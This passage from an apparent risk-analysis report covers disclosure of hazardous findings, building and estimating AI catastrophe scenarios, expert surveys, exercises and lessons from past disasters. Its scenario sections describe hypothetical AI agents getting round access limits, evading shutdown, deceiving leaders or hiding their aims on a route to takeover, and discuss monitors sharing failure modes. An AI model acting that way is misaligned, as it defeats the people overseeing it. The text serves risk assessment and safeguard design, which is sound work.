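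Consultation can reduce the danger considerably. If the ten teams agreed to publish only when at least two of them thought the result safe, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 40 to about 9 per cent. If they required a majority, it would be about 3 in a million. That last figure is far too low to rely on, because once teams talk to each other, their mistakes are no longer independent.

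Giving every team a veto can block harmless, useful results. Suppose each of ten teams independently has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly thinking such a result dangerous. The chance that at least one would block it is 89 per cent. A majority vote is therefore usually better than letting any single team publish or block a result. But someone still has to know who the other teams are, and contacting them may reveal the discovery. A trusted go-between could ask each team for its view while disclosing as little as possible.

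### How scientists disclosed the danger of mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things have a particular handedness, like a glove that fits only one hand. A mirror bacterium would be made of mirror-image versions of these molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If it could find enough food, it might spread through people, animals and plants.

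Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and doing so would probably take at least a decade. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, warned in *Science* that nobody should try. Their expertise included immunology, ecology and synthetic biology, and they had examined the danger as a group before making it public. They published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article, asked funders not to support attempts to create mirror bacteria, and invited wider discussion.

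This order was sensible because working together first gave sceptical specialists a chance to find a mistake that would have shown the danger was smaller. It also let the scientists agree on what to say, which reduced the unilateralist's curse. Publishing then let other scientists challenge the reasoning. Potential attackers could learn from the warning that such an organism might be useful to them, but they would still have needed years of work and an exceptional laboratory. The warning also reached funders and researchers early enough for them to choose different projects.

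The balance would be different for an AI method that anyone could use immediately. An institute that found one should tell the developers first and, if they can't fix the problem, publish the warning without the method. The mirror-life scientists could also make an unusually clear request, because a mirror bacterium won't exist unless somebody builds one. Many dangerous AI abilities emerge in systems that companies are building for other purposes, so an institute can't simply ask everyone not to start.

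### Openness and the proposed research code

Secrecy has a serious drawback, because outsiders can't correct a finding they can't examine. Adrian Kent caught the mistake in the Brookhaven collider report because the laboratory had published it. A secret report with the same mistake might have reached officials uncorrected. Secrecy also makes false alarms harder to detect. An institute could claim to know of a terrifying scenario, say the details were too dangerous to release, and ask for more money.

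In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposes a code to deal with both problems. He starts from the same uneven burden of proof as Price. His code has eight principles, including independent verification, and a three-level scale for scoring how well a study follows them. It also includes four levels of disclosure and a procedure for deciding disputes about information hazards. Funders, journals and laboratories could apply the code to research claims, but it doesn't certify that an AI system is safe.

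Navaie checked ten papers on AI alignment. Nine discussed their limitations properly, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. This suggests that such checks rarely happen before publication, though the review would miss any replication that appeared after the original paper. The sample is also tiny, and Navaie scored it alone. He calculates that the true share of papers with independent verification could be as high as 28 per cent.

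In a separate trial on eight papers, scorers using the code's scale agreed well, with a kappa of 0.79. This suggests that people can apply the scale consistently, but it doesn't yet show that following the code makes research more reliable. Navaie plans further tests. He also recognises that a team may hesitate to adopt demanding rules if rivals without them could publish faster. A funder could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same rules of everyone it pays and covering the cost of outside checks.

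An institute could start by publishing its work unless a named committee, including at least one outside expert, decided that a specific part was too dangerous. The committee would have to choose the mildest restriction that dealt with the danger, such as removing a working method but keeping the evidence that it worked. Two or three vetted outsiders would see the complete version and publish their opinion of it. The committee would reconsider each restriction after a fixed period, perhaps six months, because by then a developer may have fixed the weakness or somebody else may have published it.

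## Building scenarios and estimating how likely they are

A story about AI destroying civilisation is easy to write but hard to check. Researchers can make this easier by working backwards from the disaster, listing what would have to happen first and judging each step separately. Sceptics can then say which step they doubt, and anyone who finds the scenario plausible has to defend every step.

The October 2026 preprint by Sienicki and Sienicki is a good model for structuring scenarios. They divide routes to catastrophe into steps, name the barriers that could stop each route, and ask for separate evidence on every step. They call this failure-mode analysis, after an engineering method in which analysts list the ways a machine can fail and score how likely and how noticeable each failure is. They give no such scores, and a team that uses their framework has to supply its own evidence and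 numbers.

### Working back from the disaster

The team first defines the end state precisely enough that people can later agree whether it happened. "Misuse" and "loss of control" are too general to serve as scenarios because they specify no threshold or date. The team could, for example, define the end state as follows: by the end of 2035, AI agents acting outside human direction cut off electricity and communications in several countries for so long that more than a million people die.

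A team interested in extinction would have to add steps explaining how everyone else died.

Next, the team asks what would have to be true just before the end state, and what would have to be true before that, until it reaches conditions that people can investigate today. For each condition it looks for a safeguard that could stop the chain. The blackout scenario might produce this table, in the order events would happen:

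| Condition | Safeguard that could stop the chain | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Companies let AI agents operate power and telephone networks | Limits on what agents may control | Surveys of network operators |
| The agents pursue a goal nobody intended, and tests before release miss it | Tests by outsiders under realistic conditions | How well past tests predicted later behaviour |
| The agents get round the limits on their access | Separate approval for dangerous commands | Controlled attempts to break the limits |
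| Operators can't stop the agents in time | Monitoring and shutdown procedures | Timed drills |
| The outages spread, and repairs fail for weeks | Manual controls, spare parts, separate communications | Records of long blackouts |

In Sienicki and Sienicki's own sequence for an AI with the wrong goals, alignment (making a system pursue what its designers intend) fails first, followed by evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and finally preservation or recovery. They stress that real events needn't follow this order. For example, a company's tests may find the danger, but its managers may release the model anyway.

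A chain for one route can also be wrong for another. If a terrorist uses an AI model to attack the power grid, the model may be doing what its user asked, so better alignment with the user's wishes wouldn't help. The team should write a separate chain for that attack.

The last row of the table needs care because local failures usually don't spread. Sienicki and Sienicki cite research on networks that depend on each other, in which a failure in one can spread to another and then back to the first. For example, a telephone outage slows crews repairing power lines, and the longer blackout then drains the batteries at telephone masts. Mathematical models show that such cascades are possible, but a team would still need to know how a particular country's networks are connected and which backups would work without those networks.

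### Multiplying the steps

The team then estimates the probability of each condition on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole chain is the product:

P(all five) = P(first) × P(second, given the first) × … × P(fifth, given the first four)

If a team gives each of five conditions a 60 per cent chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.6^5, or about 8 per cent. If the first has a 60 per cent chance and each later one has a 90 per cent chance given that those before it hold, the chance of all five is 0.6 × 0.9^4, or about 39 per cent.

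People who agree on the probability of each condition taken alone could give either answer. Someone might think the second condition has a 90 per cent chance if the first happens and a 15 per cent chance if it doesn't. That person also gives the second condition a 60 per cent chance overall (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15). Conditions often depend on each other because they share a cause; for example, a company that tests its agents carelessly probably monitors them carelessly too.

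Safeguards can also share causes of failure. Suppose a company has two monitoring systems, each of which misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their mistakes are independent, only 1 per cent of attacks get past both. But if both rely on the same AI model, and the second misses half of the attacks that get past the first, 5 per cent get past both. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against judging protection by the number of checks.

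When people estimate a scenario's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its steps, they can make almost anything look unlikely by adding steps. Ten steps that are each 80 per cent likely give a combined probability of 11 per cent. The estimate also covers only one route to the outcome. If the team gets 2 per cent for the blackout scenario, the same million deaths could still result from an attack, an accident or something nobody has thought of.

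Detail can also make a scenario seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters and analysts about the coming year. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. Another judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then break off relations. The first group's average estimate was 0.14 per cent, and the second's was 0.47 per cent. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because every case of an invasion followed by a break is also a case of a break.

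The invasion made the break easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it. Similarly, a reader who doubts that AI agents could black out several countries may find it believable once the story has a careless contractor, a stolen password and a heatwave. Each added detail makes the story more convincing but less likely. A team can check whether this has distorted its estimates by asking one group of experts how likely the end state is and another how likely the full chain is. If the chain gets the higher estimate, at least one group has made a mistake.

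### Finding the estimate that matters most

In a chain of multiplied probabilities, halving any one of them halves the result. The most important estimate is therefore usually the one with the widest plausible range relative to its size. For the blackout, the team might start with 60 per cent for companies giving agents control of networks and 90 per cent for each later condition. If it thinks the true figure for the companies is between 50 and 70 per cent, the final answer varies only between 33 and 46 per cent. But if nobody has tested whether operators could stop the agents, the chance that they fail might be anywhere from 10 to 95 per cent, and the final answer would vary between 4 and 42 per cent.

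This team would learn far more from a timed shutdown drill than from another survey of companies. The best place for a safeguard may not be where the team would learn the most, because cost matters too. Manual controls could be the cheapest protection, and they would also help in blackouts unrelated to AI.

A useful safeguard can seem harmful if it is judged only by the chance of recovering from a catastrophe. Suppose there is an 8 per cent chance of a catastrophe that humanity recovers from and a 2 per cent chance of one that leads to permanent loss. A new safeguard lowers these chances to 2 and 1.5 per cent. The total risk falls from 10 to 3.5 per cent, but the chance of recovering from a catastrophe, if one happens, also falls, from 80 to 57 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore advise comparing total risk instead of the chance of recovery alone.

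### RAND's extinction study

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, traced scenarios through to human extinction. Michael Vermeer's team started from the hypothesis that AI posed no conclusive extinction threat, which a single convincing scenario would have refuted. Vermeer explains in *Scientific American* that the team asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. The analysis therefore left out early steps, such as how an AI might acquire that aim.

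They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and the use of geoengineering to deliberately overheat the planet. For each one, they compared the harm it could physically do with what it would take to kill the most isolated survivors.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes three ways AI might lead to nuclear war. A government might include AI in its nuclear decision-making, an AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or it might take control of weapons systems through a cyberattack. But the RAND team found no plausible way for any of these to cause human extinction. Even if an AI targeted the areas with the most fuel to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs. There also aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

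The pathogen scenario was harder to dismiss. An AI would have to obtain or design the pathogens, produce them, turn them into weapons and release them, then reach isolated survivors. Because the people who run power stations and data centres would be dying too, it would also need robots or some other way to keep itself working. The team couldn't say whether this scenario was a likely route to extinction, but couldn't rule it out.

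Geoengineering came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But the most potent industrial greenhouse gases stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, and a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people make each year, could leave nowhere habitable. The RAND report called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", according to The Sociable. But the team was unsure what AI would contribute, since a group of people with enough factories could in principle do the same.

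Judging each method separately may understate the danger. The team noted that a pathogen wouldn't need to kill more than 99 per cent of people if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. Survivors of a collapse would also be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. A thorough study would therefore include sequences of methods, although the number of combinations grows quickly with each method added.

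Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that the RAND study underrates loss of control. An AI that already ruled humanity could order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext, and it would not need to hurry. This is a good point about the last steps toward extinction, which Vermeer's team found difficult partly because the AI would have to hide its aims and act before society collapses. But someone still has to explain how an AI would gain such complete and lasting power, so the difficulty moves to an earlier step. The observatory also cites historical genocides as proof that killing a population is easy once someone controls it, but most of those genocides left survivors, and extinction requires that no one survive.

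Vermeer recommends reducing nuclear arsenals, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. Each would also block chains of events that don't involve AI. He opposes halting AI development, because people care about its benefits, but his study doesn't settle that policy question.

### Asking 272 experts

Some steps in a scenario can't be settled by experiments or past records, so teams often ask experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately and anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and then answer again. This lets them correct misunderstandings without deferring to the most senior expert.

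For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. For each of 24 risks, ranging from loss of privacy to AI-enabled weapons, the experts divided their probability among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carried on as usual, and once assuming that both took pragmatic measures against the risk.

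With business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophe was above 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, at 21.5 per cent, and was 16.6 per cent for a race between developers or states. With pragmatic measures, the average stayed above 10 per cent for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. It stayed above 5 per cent for all 24.

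These figures include harms far smaller than extinction. A harm counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, about one person in 8,000, or cost more than 100 billion dollars. Severe intangible harm, such as a global collapse of democracy, also counted. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the cost threshold in 2005, and Covid-19 cost the United States about 160 times the threshold. Two experts could therefore both answer 15 per cent while one was thinking of a stock market crash and the other of a pandemic.

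Nobody can add up the 18 risks either, because the categories overlap. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were instead independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 85 per cent. The average answers imply only that this chance is at least 21.5 per cent, the figure for dangerous capabilities.

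How the experts answered may also have raised the figures. People who are unsure tend to spread their probability fairly evenly over the options a questionnaire offers. An expert who had no idea and did this would give each of the five levels 20 per cent, which is close to the highest average for catastrophe in the study. Averages are also sensitive to a few extreme answers. If nine experts say 1 per cent and one says 90 per cent, the average is 9.9 per cent, while the median (the middle answer) is 1 per cent.

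Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe rather than measured frequencies, and they warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10 per cent line. Their data are public, so others can calculate the medians. The ranking of risks is probably more useful than the percentages. In 2030, people can also check how many of the catastrophes happened, if they can agree on which ones AI caused.

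### How an earlier tournament turned out

Some forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament have already been checked. The Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, brought together 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) and 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons. Participants made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to change each other's minds.

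The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The median AI specialist put the chance of AI causing this by 2100 at about 3 per cent, the figure Saeri and colleagues cite. The median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 per cent, and months of argument hardly narrowed the gap.

In 2025 the institute compared the tournament's shorter-term forecasts with events. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The specialists had given an AI system an 8.6 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Across four questions about AI progress, including this one, the specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25 per cent, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent.

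The specialists' more accurate answers to the four questions don't show that their extinction estimate is also better. All four questions asked how quickly AI would improve, so one mistaken belief could have made all four answers wrong. The questions also cover only the start of the chain of events that could lead to extinction. A forecaster could be wrong about mathematics competitions and right that people would keep control of a more capable system, or the reverse. Across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and the forecasters who did best on the short-run questions didn't clearly favour high or low estimates of extinction.

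Given these results, anyone who relied on the superforecasters' low 2022 estimate because they expected slow progress should now revise it. A new tournament could ask participants for the probability of each step towards the outcome as well as the outcome itself, so that when a forecast failed, the organisers would know which part of the reasoning to change.

### Asking which laws would help

Experts can also judge the safeguards in a chain. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, asked 24 US experts to assess 11 categories of law and policy for reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe. This was another three-round Delphi study, and the experts became more pessimistic about the feasibility of most categories over the rounds.

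The experts thought the two most promising categories were voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks. They considered mandatory safety standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. They also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore suggest starting with measures that don't need the federal government, and improving on them with disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours that would protect researchers from being sued for testing AI systems in good faith.

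The experts rated both how desirable and how feasible each measure was, so a measure could rate poorly because Congress was unlikely to pass it. A poor rating for audits therefore doesn't mean that they fail to reduce risk. The study was also published in March 2026 but took place in January and February 2025, well before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. Its suggestion that the states might act first fits New York's passage of the RAISE Act later in 2025. Someone would need to ask the questions again, particularly those about feasibility, to get up-to-date ratings.

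### What exercises can find out

In a tabletop exercise, people make decisions in an invented crisis while the organisers tell them what happens next. The exercise can show how a safeguard would fail, but it doesn't produce a probability. The economist Thomas Schelling, who ran crisis games for American officials during the cold war, observed that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. Other players can reveal some of those things by acting in ways the analyst didn't expect.

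In *Dark Winter*, an exercise held near Washington in June 2001, former senior officials acted as the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack. They had about 12 million doses of vaccine for a much larger population and had to choose who would get them. They also argued with state governments over who had the power to restrict travel. An expert could have estimated the number of deaths without noticing either problem.

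The death toll in the same exercise shouldn't serve as a forecast. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, which critics argued was well above the rate in most past outbreaks. That assumption partly explains why the epidemic was so large, but the confusion over who was in charge didn't depend on the exact infection rate.

For the blackout scenario, an exercise could test whether operators would stop the agents in time. Sienicki and Sienicki agree that switching agents off often works, but they point out that stopping one program may not stop a process that runs on many machines in several organisations. Someone has to notice the problem, find the agents responsible, have the authority to act, and be able to cut them off. The network also has to keep running without the agents, or operators may hesitate to switch them off even when they can.

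The organisers could invite the people who would respond to a real incident, including the engineer on night duty, the cloud company, the AI developer and a regulator. The organisers would report some odd commands on the network and record how long each decision took. The engineer might find the agents in ten minutes but then spend three hours looking for someone willing to approve a shutdown. Giving the engineer that authority in advance would fix this problem, which a better estimate of the agents' abilities wouldn't have revealed.

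Running an exercise many times makes it more useful for research. In the game *Intelligence Rising*, players lead governments and AI companies. Its designers reviewed 43 games played from 2020 to 2024 and found that good outcomes nearly always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. However, players know that nobody will really die or go bankrupt, and the designers choose the rules that reward competition. A researcher could learn more by running two versions that differ in one respect, such as whether companies must share their records, and comparing what the players do.

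### Telling good scenario work from bad

A funder can judge much of a scenario's quality without knowing whether its conclusion is right. One sign of trouble is an outcome that changes partway through, as when a report starts with a million deaths and ends with extinction. Another is treating evidence for an early step as evidence for the whole chain. It is much easier to show that a failure can spread between networks than to show that humanity could never recover from it.

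Poorly built scenarios also tend to leave out what people would do. *Democratising Risk* criticises the field for "simplistic, threat-based models", which concentrate on the danger and neglect what makes a society vulnerable to it. It also objects to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along a path people can't change. In the blackout scenario, companies choose to give agents control of networks, and governments choose whether to keep manual controls. A report that treats such choices as fixed will miss some of the cheapest safeguards.

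Good scenario studies report the routes that turned out not to lead to the end state. Vermeer's team published its finding that nuclear weapons probably couldn't kill everyone, which makes its concern about the other two methods easier to trust. If authors answer every obstacle by claiming that a superintelligent AI would find a way around it, no evidence could count against their scenario, and the funder learns nothing about where a safeguard might work.

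Analysts who estimate a scenario's likelihood in numbers should give a range for each step, explain how they combined the experts' answers, and name a result that would lower their estimate. They should also allow for the chance that the chain of steps contains a mistake, and treat the final figure as a rough judgement. The scenario needs enough detail to show where each safeguard would act, but the published version may have to omit any working method of attack.

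For an important decision, a funder could give two teams the same end state and keep them apart until both finish. The teams shouldn't share a director or rely on the same few experts. Conditions that both teams list are probably worth investigating first. If only one team lists a condition, the other can try to show that it isn't needed. If both name the same safeguard, the next study can test whether it works.

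## Whether past disasters led to preparedness

A scenario study can identify a useful safeguard years before anyone needs it, but governments often don't pay for one until after a disaster. Some people who worry about catastrophic risks therefore see a disaster as an opportunity. Chivers (2021) describes a report in which Toby Ord and his co-authors made this argument about Britain after Covid-19. They pointed out that the Second World War had left people willing to take difficult steps, and that Britain and its allies had used this willingness to create the National Health Service, the United Nations, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. They hoped the pandemic would have a similar effect, and proposed new bodies to prepare for extreme risks, including those from AI. Together, the proposals would have cost less than £50 million a year, while the pandemic had already cost Britain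 about £300 billion.

The post-war institutions built on plans made before the war ended. Britain had introduced national insurance in 1911, and William Beveridge published his plan for a welfare state in 1942. Delegates at Bretton Woods agreed to set up the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in July 1944, while the war was still being fought. The war created support for these plans, but politicians could act quickly afterwards because others had already done much of the work.

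### How a disaster could lead to preparedness

In 1984, the political scientist John Kingdon argued that policy changes when officials accept that there is a problem, experts have a workable proposal, and the political mood favours action, all at the same time. He called this a policy window. These windows close quickly, so people who want a change often prepare their proposal in advance and wait for a problem it could solve.

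Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied the focusing events that can open such windows. In his account, the public and officials learn of a focusing event at almost the same time, so officials have no time to prepare a defence and their critics gain an advantage. He also found that an event's effect depends partly on whether an organised group is ready to use it. In the United States, scientists and engineers pressed for better building rules after each big earthquake, but for a long time no comparable group did the same for hurricanes.

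For a disaster to lead to preparedness, it must attract attention, people must agree on what went wrong, and somebody must have a remedy available. Governments must then adopt the remedy and keep it working as attention fades and the people who remember the disaster retire. Governments can also respond only for show. In 2009 Birkland called many official reports on the lessons of disasters "fantasy documents", because officials write them to show that they have responded, without checking whether anything has improved.

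The response to the sinking of the *Titanic* in April 1912 went through all these stages. About 1,500 people died, and within months American and British inquiries agreed on the main faults. The ship had lifeboat places for about 1,180 of the roughly 2,200 people on board, which was legal because British rules hadn't kept up with the size of ships. A nearby ship missed the distress calls because its only radio operator had gone to bed. The remedies already existed, since shipyards knew how to fit more lifeboats and governments had agreed on the first international rules for radio at sea in 1906.

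In January 1914, thirteen countries signed the first International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. It required lifeboat places for everyone on board and a patrol to look for ice in the North Atlantic. The First World War kept it from coming into force, although some countries put parts of it into their own laws. Governments agreed on new versions in 1929, 1948, 1960 and 1974, and a UN agency still updates the rules. These updates are at least as impressive as the original convention, which might have had little lasting effect without them.

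Applying the same lesson elsewhere did harm. The *Eastland*, a steamer that carried day trippers on the Great Lakes, was already top-heavy. Its owners added lifeboats and rafts in July 1915, when a new American law on lifeboats was about to take effect. Three weeks later it rolled over at its dock in Chicago, and 844 people died. The historian George Hilton concluded that the extra weight was the deciding factor.

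### Nuclear accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and confused operators cut back the emergency cooling. The same kind of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio in 1977, and operators there made the same mistake, but their reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. Nobody had made sure that the operators in Pennsylvania learned from the Ohio incident.

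By December 1979, nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, American power companies had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, compares their performance and circulates reports of mishaps. They could build on the work of a separate nuclear regulator, which had existed since 1975, and a presidential commission, which had diagnosed the accident's causes by October. The companies also had a strong common interest in safety, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), a list of events that activists have used to argue for new policies, adds that regulation was already tightening before the accident and that companies had cancelled many planned reactors. The accident therefore strengthened an existing trend.

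Chernobyl led to binding treaties. After the reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government kept silent for two days, until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Five months later, governments adopted two conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries can ask for and give help. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), a study for the think tank Chatham House, credits the IAEA with giving cold-war rivals a place to negotiate. The Soviet Union was already a member, and the agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in the two years before the accident.

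Neither convention requires anyone to run a reactor more safely. Governments agreed fastest on these rules, which were the least burdensome, and took until 1994 to agree on a treaty on reactor safety. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Switzerland proposed strengthening that treaty, but other governments would accept only a non-binding declaration.

### The financial crisis and WannaCry

In 2009, during the global financial crisis, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, created the Financial Stability Board to watch for dangers to the world's financial system. It replaced the Financial Stability Forum, which dated from 1999, and the stricter rules on bank capital that followed built on decades of earlier agreements. Wilkinson and colleagues say governments could act because all the major economies were suffering at once, experts broadly understood how the panic had spread,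 and central banks and finance ministries had emergency powers. They conclude that crises speed up existing ways of making decisions but rarely create new ones. They also note that poorer countries had to follow rules they had little part in writing.

The US Congress later weakened some of the new safeguards. In 2018 it raised the size at which the strictest rules automatically applied to a bank from 50 billion dollars in assets to 250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about 210 billion, failed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but also criticised the weaker rules and its own supervision. NASA also reformed its safety procedures after *Challenger*, but investigators found many of the same organisational faults behind the loss of a second shuttle in 2003.

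In May 2017, WannaCry, a program that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, spread to more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It disrupted over a third of National Health Service trusts in England and cost the service £92 million. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Britain then centralised its response to cyberattacks, helped by the National Cyber Security Centre, which had opened in autumn 2016.

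Little changed internationally after WannaCry. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that no institution had authority over such an attack or a procedure ready for it. They credit WannaCry with helping states agree that hospitals and other vital services are off limits, but the UN principles they cite date from 2015, so the attack at most gave states a reason to reaffirm a rule they already had. Six weeks after WannaCry, the NotPetya attack spread partly through the same weakness in Windows and crippled several multinational companies.

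### Covid-19 and the pandemic agreement

Having an institution in place was not enough to prepare the world for Covid-19. The World Health Organization (WHO) had existed for more than 70 years when the disease appeared, and its members had strengthened their rules on reporting outbreaks after SARS, another respiratory disease, spread in 2003. In 2019 an international index rated the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for an epidemic. Yet countries chose very different strategies and competed for vaccines. Governments have recorded more than 7 million deaths, and Wilkinson and colleagues cite an estimate of between 19 and 36 million excess deaths.

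WHO's members amended the reporting rules again in 2024, and in May 2025 they adopted a Pandemic Agreement after more than three years of negotiation. But countries can't join it until members approve an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines and drugs developed from them. Members had aimed to approve the annex in May 2026. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect, and the United States has left WHO. Whether the agreement shows that the pandemic led to preparedness depends partly on how many countries have ratified it.

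The conventions adopted after Chernobyl mostly required governments to share information and answer requests for help. The pathogen annex to the WHO pandemic agreement is harder to agree on because it deals with valuable goods. Poorer countries want a share of the vaccines in return for their samples, and richer countries want to protect their drug companies. People still disagree about whether the COVID-19 virus escaped from a laboratory, so they draw different lessons about what to prevent.

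South Korea was better prepared to test for Covid-19 because of an earlier outbreak of a related disease, MERS, which killed 38 people there in 2015. After that outbreak, the government changed the law so that regulators could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. When Covid-19 appeared, the country's laboratories had an approved test within weeks, in February 2020. It helped that the new disease resembled MERS, that only five years had passed, and that many of the same officials were still in their jobs.

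### What happens after disasters in general

Individual cases can't show how often disasters lead to reform. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) looked for a general pattern in reports that 85 countries made under a UN programme between 2007 and 2015. Each country rated its own progress from 1 to 5 on 22 tasks, such as early warning and emergency planning. The researchers tested whether ratings improved more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 in countries whose disasters in the first period had been unusually frequent, deadly or costly. They judged what was unusual for each country using a database of 10,976 floods, storms, earthquakes and other events from 1970 to 2011.

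Most countries' preparedness improved, but those with unusually bad disasters generally improved no more than the others. The correlations between disaster severity and improvement were very weak and slightly negative. Japan and Chile, for example, both suffered economic losses more than three times their 30-year averages, including Japan's losses from the 2011 tsunami. Chile's average preparedness rating rose by 0.85 points, the second-largest rise in the study, while Japan's didn't change.

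One finding partly supports the idea that disasters lead to preparedness. In some comparisons, countries with unusually large economic losses improved more on two groups of tasks, making disaster risk a political priority and strengthening preparedness. But this depended on how many years the researchers used to calculate normal losses.

In *Exploring disaster impacts on adaptation actions in 549 cities worldwide* (Nohrstedt, Hileman and colleagues, 2022), the same research group compared 3,604 measures that cities reported in 2018 and 2019 with 673 disasters in the surrounding regions over the preceding years. The number of deaths generally made no difference to how much cities did. Economic losses led to more measures against the same kind of disaster, but only in countries with stable governments and officials appointed on merit. Cities were also more likely to act after recent disasters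 than after older ones.

Cities that had more disasters took fewer measures against other kinds of disaster. This fits the fear, shared by Ord and his co-authors, that governments will prepare only for the most recent catastrophe. For example, a country may build excellent flood walls after a terrible flood but be no better prepared for anything else.

Both of these studies rely on what governments report about themselves. *Assessing the myth of disaster risk reduction in the wake of catastrophic floods* (Nohrstedt, Mondino and colleagues, 2024) uses a more direct measure, deaths. It found that death rates in 23 of the world's most flood-prone countries had rarely fallen after the deadliest floods, even after adjusting for the size of later floods.

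### Why governments neglect prevention even after a disaster

Politicians may get little credit for preparing for disasters. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in 3,141 American counties from 1988 to 2004. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief money but not, on average, for money spent on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

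They suggest that voters may reward relief more than prevention because relief often arrives as a payment to a particular person, such as a farmer who has lost a crop, whereas a flood wall protects everyone in the area. People also can't see the damage that a wall prevented, and the benefit may come years later, when another president can take the credit. These reasons would apply at least as strongly to work on preventing an AI catastrophe, because success would mean that nothing visible happened. But the 15-dollar estimate comes from hazards that return regularly, so it can't be used to estimate what a dollar of AI research would save.

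Living through a disaster doesn't seem to make people more willing to fund preparedness. In *Ready When the Big One Comes*, Bechtel and Mannino (2021) asked 2,618 Americans to divide 100 million dollars between disaster preparedness and relief. People who had lived through disasters gave no more to preparedness than others did, though patient people gave more. Telling respondents how well prevention works raised their support for it. Bechtel and Mannino also found that support for a dam that would prevent about 20 million dollars of flood damage depended on whether it would cost 2, 8 or 14 million. Someone seeking money for prevention may therefore do better to explain its costs and benefits than to rely on people's memories of past disasters.

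A disaster can also use up the money and staff that prevention needs. Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy*, built a model of this for climate policy. A disaster makes voters expect more disasters, so they want the government to do more to limit climate change. But it also reduces the country's output to:

Y = A × K × (1 − δ)

K is the country's capital (its buildings, machines and roads), A is how productive that capital is, and δ is the share of output that the disaster destroys. The government must pay for rebuilding out of what is left, and if rebuilding takes enough of it, long-term policy suffers even though voters care more about it. The worst disasters may be especially likely to have this effect, because once people expect another disaster, more fear adds less to their demand for prevention, while the cost of rebuilding keeps growing.

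Galanis and colleagues illustrate the model with eight great storms that hit western Europe in 1990. Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands had by far the most unusual year, and over the following decade they passed fewer laws to limit climate change than 12 other countries in the region. Galanis and colleagues do not present this as a test of the model, and it is weak even as an illustration. Counting laws gives a minor programme the same weight as a major tax. Finland and the Netherlands introduced carbon taxes in 1990 and Denmark did so in 1992, well before most of the countries in the comparison. The laws also address the causes of climate change, not preparation for storms.

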